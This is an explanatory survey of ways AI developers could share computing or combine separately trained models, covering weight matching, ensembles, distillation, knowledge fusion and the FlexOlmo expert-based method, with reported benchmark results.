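The best argument for training one model together is that computing power largely decides who can compete. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might catch up through better ideas, imitation or training on the leaders' outputs, and concludes that these methods probably can't close the gap. Pooling computing power addresses the shortage directly. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their models, doubling the computing lowers the loss by about 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 10%.

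Two partners are rarely enough to match the largest developers, however. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A joint run also pools only part of the cost, because most of the computing that AI companies buy goes into experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Partners that also shared experiments would save more, since each idea would need testing only once, but they would have to show each other nearly everything they know.

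### The case against

Developers have good reason to expect competitors to use whatever they reveal. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computing, though OpenAI had published little about how it worked. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates, on what it calls patchy evidence, that this technique can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to pass on much of a strong model's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion.

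According to the Chinese report, for example, SpaceX's own xAI unit spent months training a coding model on Claude's outputs, and its engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary after Anthropic cut off their access. The cutoff came in mid-May 2026, the same month the two companies announced their rental deal.

A model's weights are worth even more to a competitor than its answers. A competitor that copies a published idea still has to run its own training, which Epoch AI estimates takes perhaps three months, and the leader makes further progress in the meantime. A partner in a joint run gets the finished model on the same day as the leader. The leading company therefore gives up its lead by sharing a run, while its partner gives up little.

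Epoch AI points out that knowledge also flows from smaller developers to larger ones, particularly when the smaller ones publish their models. Secrecy is therefore less valuable than companies tend to assume, but a leading company still has no reason to share its weights, because it can read the published work without doing so.

A joint run makes most sense for developers that are each far too small to compete alone, have not yet committed to an architecture and can start on the same day. For two companies at the frontier, renting a rival's cluster brings most of the benefit of pooling hardware, and each keeps a model the other doesn't have.

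## Combining models that were trained separately

Two companies that trained different models on different schedules could still try to combine the finished models. Mismatched units make it hard to combine the weights, but they don't prevent the companies from combining the outputs.

### Git Re-Basin

The best-known method for lining up the units of two networks is *Git Re-Basin*, which Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa published in September 2022. It reorders one network's units to match the other's, without changing the function that the reordered network computes.

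In the two-unit example, networks A and B have their units in opposite orders. Each unit has one input weight and one output weight. To match the units, the method scores each pair, one from each network, by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding the products.

| | B's unit 1 (−1, −1) | B's unit 2 (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 (1, 1) | −2 | 2 |
| A's unit 2 (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 |

Keeping B's units in their original order gives a total score of −4, and swapping them gives 4. After the swap, B has the same weights as A, so averaging the two gives A instead of a network that returns 0 for every input.

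Within one layer, standard algorithms quickly find the best pairing of units, even when there are hundreds. In a deep network, the best order for each layer depends on the order of the layers next to it, and Ainsworth's team proved that finding the best combination is intractable in general. Their algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time until no layer can improve further, which takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. They also tried matching units that respond alike to the same images, which gave similar results. A third method, which searches for the order with the lowest loss, worked slightly better but was much slower.

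Reordering eliminated the loss barrier between digit recognisers trained on MNIST. It also did so for ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a first for two independently trained networks of that type, but only when the network was much wider (32 times, according to Ito and colleagues). A barrier remained at ordinary width. On ImageNet, reordering removed 67% of the barrier.

Ainsworth's team also considered organisations that cannot pool their data. They divided CIFAR-100 so that one network saw 20% of the pictures from half of the classes and 80% from the other half, and gave the remaining pictures to a second network. After reordering, a network with the average of their weights had a lower test loss than either, though not a higher accuracy. A network trained on all the data did better, and so did averaging the two networks' predictions.

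### Averaging very wide networks

In October 2025, Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of widened classifiers without reordering. The two parents in each pair had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The table shows how much worse their average was than the parents.

| Network | Width, relative to the usual | Images | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Rise in loss |
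|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | 16× | Digits | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| Three hidden layers | 16× | Clothing | 2.5 | 0.056 |
| VGG-11 | 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-20 | 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 0.087 |

A very wide network can contain two smaller ones. Suppose networks C and D each have four units and return their input, but C uses only units 1 and 2 while D uses only units 3 and 4.

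- C has w = (1, −1, 0, 0) and a = (1, −1, 0, 0).
- D has w = (0, 0, 1, −1) and a = (0, 0, 1, −1).

Their average has w = a = (½, −½, ½, −½). For x = 3, units 1 and 3 each produce 1.5, and the output is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.5. Averaging halved both the input and output weights of each network, so each contributes a quarter of its original output, but the two contributions do not interfere. Doubling the output restores the correct answer, 3.

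An image classifier picks the class with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores doesn't change its choice. But it makes the classifier less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores before measuring the loss, and the figures in the table include that correction.

Real networks divide the units less neatly. The important property is that each network's weights give nearly zero when they multiply the other network's activations, which Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality. It depends on strong weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling weights towards zero and leaves many units almost inactive. With a thirtieth of the usual weight decay, the barriers were large again.

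Solving the problem by widening the network with three hidden layers increases it from 0.9 million weights to 141 million, even for the simple task of recognising small pictures of digits.

### Reordering units to keep two networks apart

*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, November 2026) combined the two ideas. Its method reorders the units of one network so that the network interferes as little as possible with the other, whereas *Git Re-Basin* makes the two networks as similar as possible. If C and D both used units 1 and 2, the method would move D's active units to positions 3 and 4.

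The two parent models again shared an architecture and training data but had different random initialisations. The table gives their mean accuracy and loss, then the results for equal mixtures of the two. The version of the new method used here is based on how the units respond to a small sample of images.

| Network and images | Weights | Parents: accuracy, loss | Plain average: accuracy | *Git Re-Basin* matching: accuracy | New method: accuracy, loss |
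|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, digits | 0.9 million | 97.6%, 0.078 | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1%, 0.093 |
| Three hidden layers, clothing | 0.9 million | 87.9%, 0.341 | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1%, 0.410 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 9 million | 86.7%, 0.393 | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0%, 0.382 |
| ResNet-20 at 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 75 million | 91.9%, 0.249 | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0%, 0.249 |
| ResNet-20 at 32× width, CIFAR-100 | 300 million | 74.5%, 0.915 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2%, 0.974 |

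On CIFAR-10, the merged networks performed as well as the original networks, and VGG-11 did so at its ordinary width. The other merged networks lost 0.5 to 2.8 points.

Ito and colleagues also merged networks that had learned different things. They trained one wide ResNet-20 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, then reordered one network's weights and added them to the other's. Adding avoids the shrinkage that averaging causes. The merged network was 83.3% accurate, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two original networks' predictions. However, each output covered one class from each half, so the merged network never had to distinguish between the two classes that shared an output. A network of the same size trained on all ten classes reached 91.9% on the harder task of telling all ten apart.

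All of these networks are image classifiers. Ito and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Language models with independent origins

Apparently nobody has yet merged two independently trained large language models without losing performance. Li and Shen came closest in June 2026, with pairs of models of up to 7 billion weights. *Git Re-Basin*'s method, adapted to language models, made no useful difference at a billion weights. The loss barrier between the models was 4.75 with it and 4.60 without it.

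Part of the reason is that two language models can differ in more than the order of their units. If one model stores two quantities, p and q, in two positions of a token's running list of numbers, another can store mixtures such as p + q and p − q there, and its layers can undo the mixing when they read them. The two models compute the same thing, but no reordering turns one into the other. Li and Shen used training to find the mixing that best lines up two models, adjusting both at once. For the largest pairs, this took about a day on four GPUs.

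Their results after alignment are below.

| Pair | Training text | Perplexity of the parents | Perplexity of the equal mixture | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | One collection, with and without duplicates | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | One collection, with and without duplicates | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | Two different collections | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 | 0.55 |
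| OLMo, 7 billion | Two separate runs | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 | 1.53 |

Both models in each pair had the same architecture and tokenizer, which the method requires. The Pythia pairs also had nearly the same training text, which makes them an easy case. Even so, the merged models lost much of the original models' ability. On SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, merging the two models with a billion weights each produced a model that scored 64.4%, down from 83.9% for an original model. Merging them without alignment produced a model that scored 35.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

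The barriers probably look better than they should, because Li and Shen used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both to fit the alignment and to test the result. In the largest Pythia pair, a mixture of 90% of one model and 10% of the other had a perplexity of 9.7, well below either parent's. The fitting evidently adapted the mixture to Wikipedia text, which would not help it on other tasks.

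Models with different architectures are even harder to combine. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that merging methods overwhelmingly assume the same starting weights and architecture, and often the same tokenizer. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026), it remains unclear whether very different models with billions of weights can be merged by resizing their weights and averaging them. *Transport and Merge* (2026) reports success at a more limited goal, which is to improve a small model that is weak in some language or specialism. Its method uses a small set of examples to match the small model's activations to those of a stronger model with a different architecture, then transfers weights from the stronger model. The small model improves, but a company that already had the stronger one gains nothing.

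### Versions of one checkpoint

Merging is routine when the models are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because the shared start keeps their units matched and their weights close. The merged model also needs no more resources to run than one of the original models. Song and Zheng describe free merging software, as well as merged models that have topped public rankings.

Small differences between models do little harm when the models are combined. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares two models that started from the same published weights and trained on the same examples with different random seeds. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points along the straight line between their weights. Longer fine-tuning raises the barrier between models, but in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) it stayed below 0.35 even after five times the recommended amount of training. Those models were fine-tuned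 with LoRA, a common technique that restricts how far fine-tuning can change the weights.

Merging specialised models is harder because their changes can conflict. In *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026) merged three versions of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, one specialised in mathematics, one in programming and one in following instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got right.

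| Model | Maths | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 before fine-tuning | 4.3 | 0.0 | 20.9 |
| Maths specialist | 65.5 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Programming specialist | 9.7 | 32.9 | 27.0 |
| Instruction specialist | 12.6 | 1.2 | 66.2 |
| Plain average of the three | 40.1 | 18.3 | 40.7 |
| Maurya's method | 58.6 | 28.1 | 57.9 |

A plain average of the specialist models keeps more than half of each one's score, while Maurya's method keeps between 85% and 89%. Maurya's method merges the layers in order and adjusts each one to the activations it will receive from the layers already merged, so errors do not build up. It needs a few hundred sample inputs per task but no further training.

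Merging loses more accuracy as the number of specialist models grows. When Maurya's method merged eight versions of an image model, each fine-tuned for a different task, the merged model averaged 84.9% accuracy, against 90.4% for the separate specialists. With 20 versions, it averaged 80.1%, against 89.8%. Widening part of the merged network recovered about one point, which suggests that a network of the original size is slightly too small to hold 20 specialists.

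A shared checkpoint can also be extended without changing its weights, as in FlexOlmo, which attaches separately trained experts to it.

### Ensembles

Companies A and B use different architectures and tokenizers, so they cannot use any method that needs matching weights. They can still run both models on the same input and combine the predictions, which is called ensembling.

If A's model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and B's gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.51 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.41. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.35, for a loss of 1.05. An average of probabilities never has a higher loss than the mean of the models' losses, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Averaging the models' weights, however, can produce a model with a higher loss than that mean. Even when probabilities are averaged, the loss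 can be higher than that of the better model, as it is here.

The models must receive the same prompt, and their predictions must refer to the same tokens. If model A's tokenizer treats "unhappy" as one token and model B's splits it into "un" and "happy", B's probability for the word is the probability of "un" times the probability of "happy" after "un". Converting probabilities this way takes extra computation and gets complicated when the pieces overlap. Some ensembles avoid it by having each model write a complete answer and then choosing among the answers, so the models only need to share the prompt.

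An ensemble requires no further training, but each answer takes as much computation as running all its members. If the models stay in separate data centres, they also have to exchange a lot of data. The probabilities for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens take up 256 kilobytes at two bytes each, so generating 50 tokens a second requires about 100 megabits a second for a single conversation. Sending only the probabilities of the most likely tokens cuts this to almost nothing.

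Joint training is usually better when the separate models are trained on different kinds of data. In the test with the divided CIFAR-10 classes, the ensemble reached 79.5% accuracy, against 91.9% for a network trained on all the classes. A plain average gives a network trained on no pictures of a certain kind the same weight as one trained on thousands.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids running several models for each query by training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from its probabilities, which contain more information per token. If the teacher assigns 90% to "Canberra" and 8% to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", the student learns both the answer and the most plausible mistake.

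A student model can learn from a teacher's output probabilities if the two share a vocabulary or there is a way to translate between their vocabularies. To learn from the teacher's text, it needs only prompts and answers, because its own tokenizer can process any text. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune models from the Qwen and Llama families, which other companies had built.

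Distillation is also cheap. Epoch AI estimates that passing on much of a strong model's reasoning ability takes 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text that DeepSeek-V3 trained on. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the strong model's answers would cost $40,000. However, the student must already be a capable model, and its developer has to pay for that earlier training.

Distillation suits companies on different schedules better than a joint run does, because the teacher can be months ahead of the student. However, the teacher's owner gets nothing unless the companies also distil in the other direction, and neither company has used the other's chips to train a larger model. The student learns only what the teacher shows in its responses to the prompts, and tends to stay behind the teacher on everything else.

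### Knowledge fusion

Knowledge fusion extends distillation to several teachers with different architectures. The method that made it known for language models, FuseLLM, appeared in 2024. It combined Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, three models with 7 billion weights each that different organisations had trained separately. It works in four steps:

1. Each model reads the same text and computes the probabilities of the next token at every position.
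2. A program translates the probabilities into the vocabulary of one of the models, the target. In this case the target was Llama-2.
3. The program combines the three sets of probabilities, either by averaging them or by taking those of the model that predicted the text best.
4. The target trains further on the text. It learns to predict the actual next token and also to match the combined probabilities.

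FuseLLM produces a single model with the target's architecture, which takes no more computing to run than the target. This model improved on Llama-2 in reasoning, common sense and programming. But the method only improved an existing 7-billion-weight model, and three organisations could achieve much more by pooling their computing to train a larger one.

The organisations have to agree on the text, and each must supply its model's probabilities. Storing these in full is impractical, because a billion tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 would take 64 terabytes per model. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each position reduces this to about 60 gigabytes. According to *NinaXander* (2026), avoiding the need for compatible weights means translating between vocabularies and doing additional training. The paper's own approach keeps both models frozen and converts one model's activations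 into a form the other can process.

### Federated distillation

In federated distillation, participants learn from each other's predictions during training. Each has private data and may use a different model architecture, but they all share a set of examples, which need no labels. In every round, each participant sends its predictions for the shared examples to a server. The server averages them, and each participant trains its model to match the average before training on its private data again.

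For image classifiers, sending predictions instead of weights greatly reduces traffic. Predictions for 5,000 common pictures in ten classes take 200 kilobytes at four bytes per number, while the weights of the 75-million-weight ResNet take 300 megabytes. The saving can disappear with language models, because they make a prediction for every token in the vocabulary at each position. At two bytes per number, predictions for 10 million tokens of common text and a vocabulary of 128,000 take 2.6 terabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the weights of a 7-billion-weight model. The participants would again have to send only the predictions for the most likely tokens.

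In the example of the two sites with different data, site A would predict 1 and site B would predict 4 on a common example x = 1. Training both models towards the average of these predictions would move them towards w = 2.5. Averaging the weights equally after long separate training gave the same result, while joint training gave the better value of 3.4. In this simple network, averaging the predictions is equivalent to averaging the weights.

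FedMD, a method published by Daliang Li and Junpu Wang in 2019, lets models with different architectures learn from each other's predictions on a common set of examples. With ten participants, the models were on average about 20% more accurate than without cooperation, and only a few percent less accurate than if each had been trained on everyone's data. Li and Wang tested only small image classifiers, and the common examples have to resemble the participants' private data for the predictions to be informative.

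### Developers' terms

Distillation is the technically easiest way for two companies to learn from each other's models, but between competitors it is usually a breach of contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Google has a similar rule for its Gemini API, and Anthropic forbids using its services to train competing models without its approval. Two companies that wanted to distil from each other's models would therefore need a separate agreement.

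Developers who publish their models' weights differ on whether others may use the models' output to train new ones. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using its output to improve any other large language model. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly permits distillation.

Such terms are hard to enforce. They bind the customer who accepted them, but not necessarily someone who finds the answers published elsewhere, and a customer who is distilling a model can look like any other heavy user. Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were about training that had already happened. Commercial developers also limit what a student model can learn by returning text with few or no probabilities, and some hide their models' full reasoning. These limits also rule out ensembles and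 FuseLLM-style fusion that need full probabilities, unless the developer cooperates.

Sharing weights could create the same problem if merging methods improve. Li and Shen warn that a merged model could contain proprietary abilities from a published checkpoint, and it could be hard to prove where they came from. Owners might then publish fewer checkpoints, they warn.

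## FlexOlmo, which adds contributions made at different times

Ensembles and distillation combine models whose owners never planned to combine them. In July 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a method in which contributors all start from one public model, called the anchor, so that their work can be combined later. Anyone with data can download the anchor, train an addition called an expert whenever they like, and send back the expert instead of the data. The experts then run together as one network, and owners can later withdraw their own.

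### Branch-Train-Merge

The approach goes back to *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), which trained a seed model on mixed text, made eight copies, trained each on one kind of text, such as court opinions, and combined their predictions. With 1.3 billion weights per copy, this ensemble reached a perplexity of 14.6, against 16.3 for an ordinary model with the same training budget. Averaging the copies' weights also worked, but only after a seed phase. When the copies shared only their random starting weights, the averaged models had perplexities in the thousands, much as Frankle's larger image classifiers failed without shared training. In a bigger test, the researchers added 64 specialised models in four batches, starting later ones from averages of earlier ones. The result matched a single model trained with 2.5 times the computing.

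*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) merges the copies into one mixture of experts, which avoids running every copy for each answer. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. The method averages the attention parts and keeps the feed-forward parts as separate experts. But the merged network needs more training on all the data together, which is impossible if the owners cannot pool their data.

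### Training beside a frozen model

FlexOlmo does without that joint training. Its anchor has 7 billion weights, and Ai2 trained it on a trillion tokens of public web text, using 512 GPUs for three days. Each data owner then takes four steps:

1. It copies the feed-forward part of every layer, so that each layer has two identical experts, the public one and its own.
2. It freezes everything that came with the anchor, including the public expert and the attention parts.
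3. It trains its own expert on its own data, for 50 billion tokens in the experiments. A small component called the router decides how much each token uses either expert.
4. It sends back the expert, which has about 4.3 billion weights, and its part of the router.

An expert reads a token's running list of numbers and adds its result to that list. No owner may change the other layers that read and write the list, so each position in it keeps the same meaning on every owner's machines. The units inside each expert can be in any order, because nobody averages the experts' weights.

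The experts don't fit together perfectly, because an expert in layer 20 of the merged network receives lists already altered by other owners' experts in earlier layers, and it wasn't trained with those experts. But every owner has trained its expert to work alongside the same public one. When Shi and colleagues left out this training alongside the public expert, the merged model's average test score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, little better than the public model's 36.9.

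### How the router chooses

The router holds one row of numbers for each expert, and each row is as long as the token's list. To score an expert, the router multiplies that expert's row by the token's list, position by position, and adds up the products. For example, if the lists have two numbers, the rows might be (1, 1) for the public expert, (2, 0) for a news expert and (0, 2) for a maths expert.

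| Token | Public | News | Maths | News, minus 0.5 | Maths, minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a news story: (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| From an ordinary web page: (1.2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The news owner trains only the news row, and the maths owner only the maths row. Both measure their scores against the same frozen public row, which puts the scores on a common scale. The organiser can therefore join the experts by stacking the rows, without further training.

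However, the news row was never trained against the maths row. A row trained only against the public expert may score some tokens too highly, as the news row does with the ordinary token. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from each owner's score, which returns that token to the public expert. Without the constant, the model's average score fell by about a point.

Each row of the router starts as the average of 1,000 document summaries, which a separate model makes from the owner's text. Rows that started from random numbers ended up too similar. The finished network runs the four highest-scoring experts for each token, since using more did not improve results on the MMLU knowledge test. An optional last step tunes the router on public text that resembles the private data.

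### Scores

Ai2 acted as all the data owners, dividing text it already had into seven sets that stood in for private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The table shows the first comparison, which used the public text and three of these sets.

| Model | Average of eight test groups | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
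| Trained further on maths only | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Trained further on code only | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Weighted average of the models' weights | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Ensemble, as in *Branch-Train-Merge* | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| *Branch-Train-MiX*, final training on public text only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo with a tuned router | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
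| Joint training, same computing, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo kept all of the maths specialist's ability, while averaging and ensembling lost most of it. At programming, FlexOlmo fell short of the code specialist. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) describes the result as very close to a model trained on all the data, but in the table FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the gain from joint training. The paper also reports a 41% improvement over the public model, whereas the averages here imply 30%.

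Shi and colleagues then added the other four experts to the first three, the closest they come to a model that grows over time. On a wider range of tests, the public model averaged 42.4, and every model trained further on a single dataset scored lower. The model combining all seven experts with the public one scored 52.4, compared with 47.6 for the best ensemble.

The method also improved a stronger model. The researchers trained a maths expert and a code expert from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 that had seen 4 trillion tokens. The combined model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for the released OLMo 2, which continued from the same checkpoint with equal training compute. But the combined model needs 2.5 times as much computing to answer a question.

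### Withdrawing an expert

To remove an owner's contribution, the organiser deletes the owner's expert and router row. Nothing else needs to change, because no other weights were trained on that owner's data. In Project Tapestry's scheme, completely removing a member's contribution would mean repeating all the training that came after it.

Shi and colleagues tested deletion by removing the news expert. The score for news writing dropped, and other scores hardly changed. It was a mild test, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing without having trained on news, against 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Deletion also works only where the organiser controls the copies, because an owner cannot recall an expert that somebody has downloaded.

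An expert can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths set and counted how many the models completed almost word for word. FlexOlmo with the maths expert reproduced 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the set. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one document can affect the weights.

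### Successors in 2026

Shi and colleagues froze the shared layers completely, which proved too strict for the later stages of training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) started from a finished chat model and added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. Each expert was fine-tuned separately, and the maths and code experts also had further pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert could not learn the special tokens that mark a call to a tool, and scored 20.3 instead of 46.4. The paper's method, BAR, therefore lets each expert's training change some shared layers, and averages the changed layers when it combines the experts.

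BAR's average score was 49.1, up from 31.3 for the original model. Retraining one model on everything gave 50.5, while averaging whole models after the same separate training gave 6.5, which is nearly useless. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the programming score from 33.4 to 49.9 and moved no other score by more than two points, so owners can both add and improve experts at different times. However, the chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, below the 43.2 from full retraining.

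BAR also loses some of what made FlexOlmo attractive to owners of private data. Training its router requires collecting a 5% sample of the fine-tuning data from every field in one place. The averaged layers also contain a trace of every expert, so deleting an expert no longer removes all of its influence.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, offer a way to avoid both problems. They use a formula to compute the router from running totals that each owner's data adds to separately. To withdraw an owner, the organiser subtracts that owner's share from the totals and applies the formula again. A departing expert can also be removed from a plain average. If three experts' values for a shared weight average 5 and the departing expert's value is 8, the other two must average (3 × 5 − 8) / 2 = 3.5. The experts must still have the same architecture.

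Experts can be much smaller than Ai2's. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) stored six of them as compressed differences from the public expert. This cut the model from 33 billion weights to 11 billion, and its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2. But their tests included no news writing or programming, and they shrank the news expert by 99.96%, which leaves it almost identical to the public one. The score may have risen partly because some experts had been making answers to general questions worse.

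Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, argue that sorting data into fixed fields in advance limits a model's quality. They train all the experts together and let each document use only a limited pool of them, so that specialised groups form without labels. Keeping only a quarter of the experts then lowers performance by about one percentage point, compared with ten in an ordinary mixture of experts. However, the method requires a single joint run, so it doesn't help owners who train at different times.

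### Companies on different schedules

Company B, which started 45 days after company A, could not send A useful updates because A's weights had changed by then. FlexOlmo avoids this problem because its anchor stays fixed, so an expert that B trains in March fits as well as one that A trained in January. The owners exchange nothing during training, unlike the machines in SPES, which synchronise each expert during the run.

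The owners must all accept exactly the same anchor checkpoint, along with its tokenizer and the design of its shared layers. *KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a related scheme that uses a digital fingerprint to confirm that all contributors start from identical weights. Routing between specialists was harder even when their starting checkpoints were only one training stage apart. Two companies that have each designed their own model would have to set both aside and build on a third.

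FlexOlmo also pools data much more than computing. Its seven experts trained on a total of 350 billion tokens, about a third as many as the anchor, and that training could not improve the frozen layers. Somebody with a large cluster still has to train the anchor first. The method is therefore much more useful to a hospital or publisher with valuable text and few chips than to two developers who want to train a larger model than either could alone.

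### Replacing the anchor

An anchor that never changes falls behind newer models. If Ai2 released a better one, the existing experts would not fit it, because its layers would use the positions in each token's list differently. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading the anchor currently means retraining every expert. For FlexOlmo's seven experts, that would take another 350 billion tokens, and each owner would need to still have its data, have the chips and be willing to retrain. If an owner has deleted its data, its expert will work only with the old anchor.

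The same problem arises whenever a fine-tuned model's base is updated, and several groups have tried to transfer the fine-tuning changes to the new version. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds these changes to the new version's weights. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 10 to 12 and that weight is 11 in the new base, the result is 13. This often worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the new version directly. It presumably depends on the new version having been developed from the old one, or at least on the units still matching.

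*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) first reorders the weights when the units do not match, much as *Git Re-Basin* does, and needs no data. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead uses a few labelled examples to find which changes point in a helpful direction on the new model, and drops the rest. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) uses a small set of examples to match the two models' internal signals, and reports success even when the new model has a different width or number of layers.

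All of these methods transfer the results of fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights only a little. A FlexOlmo expert has 4.3 billion weights and has trained on 50 billion tokens. When Morrison and colleagues averaged models after further pretraining, performance collapsed to 6.5, which suggests that such training changes the weights a lot. An expert would therefore probably be harder to transfer than the results of fine-tuning.

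Sometimes the old and new models have no corresponding parts to match. *Heirloom* (2026) deals with small personal add-ons to a language model on a phone, where the next model has fewer layers, mostly of another type, and numbers its tokens differently. It distils the old personalised model into the new one. A FlexOlmo owner could do the same with its old expert, but distillation needs suitable text, and an owner that still has its private text could instead train a new expert on it directly.
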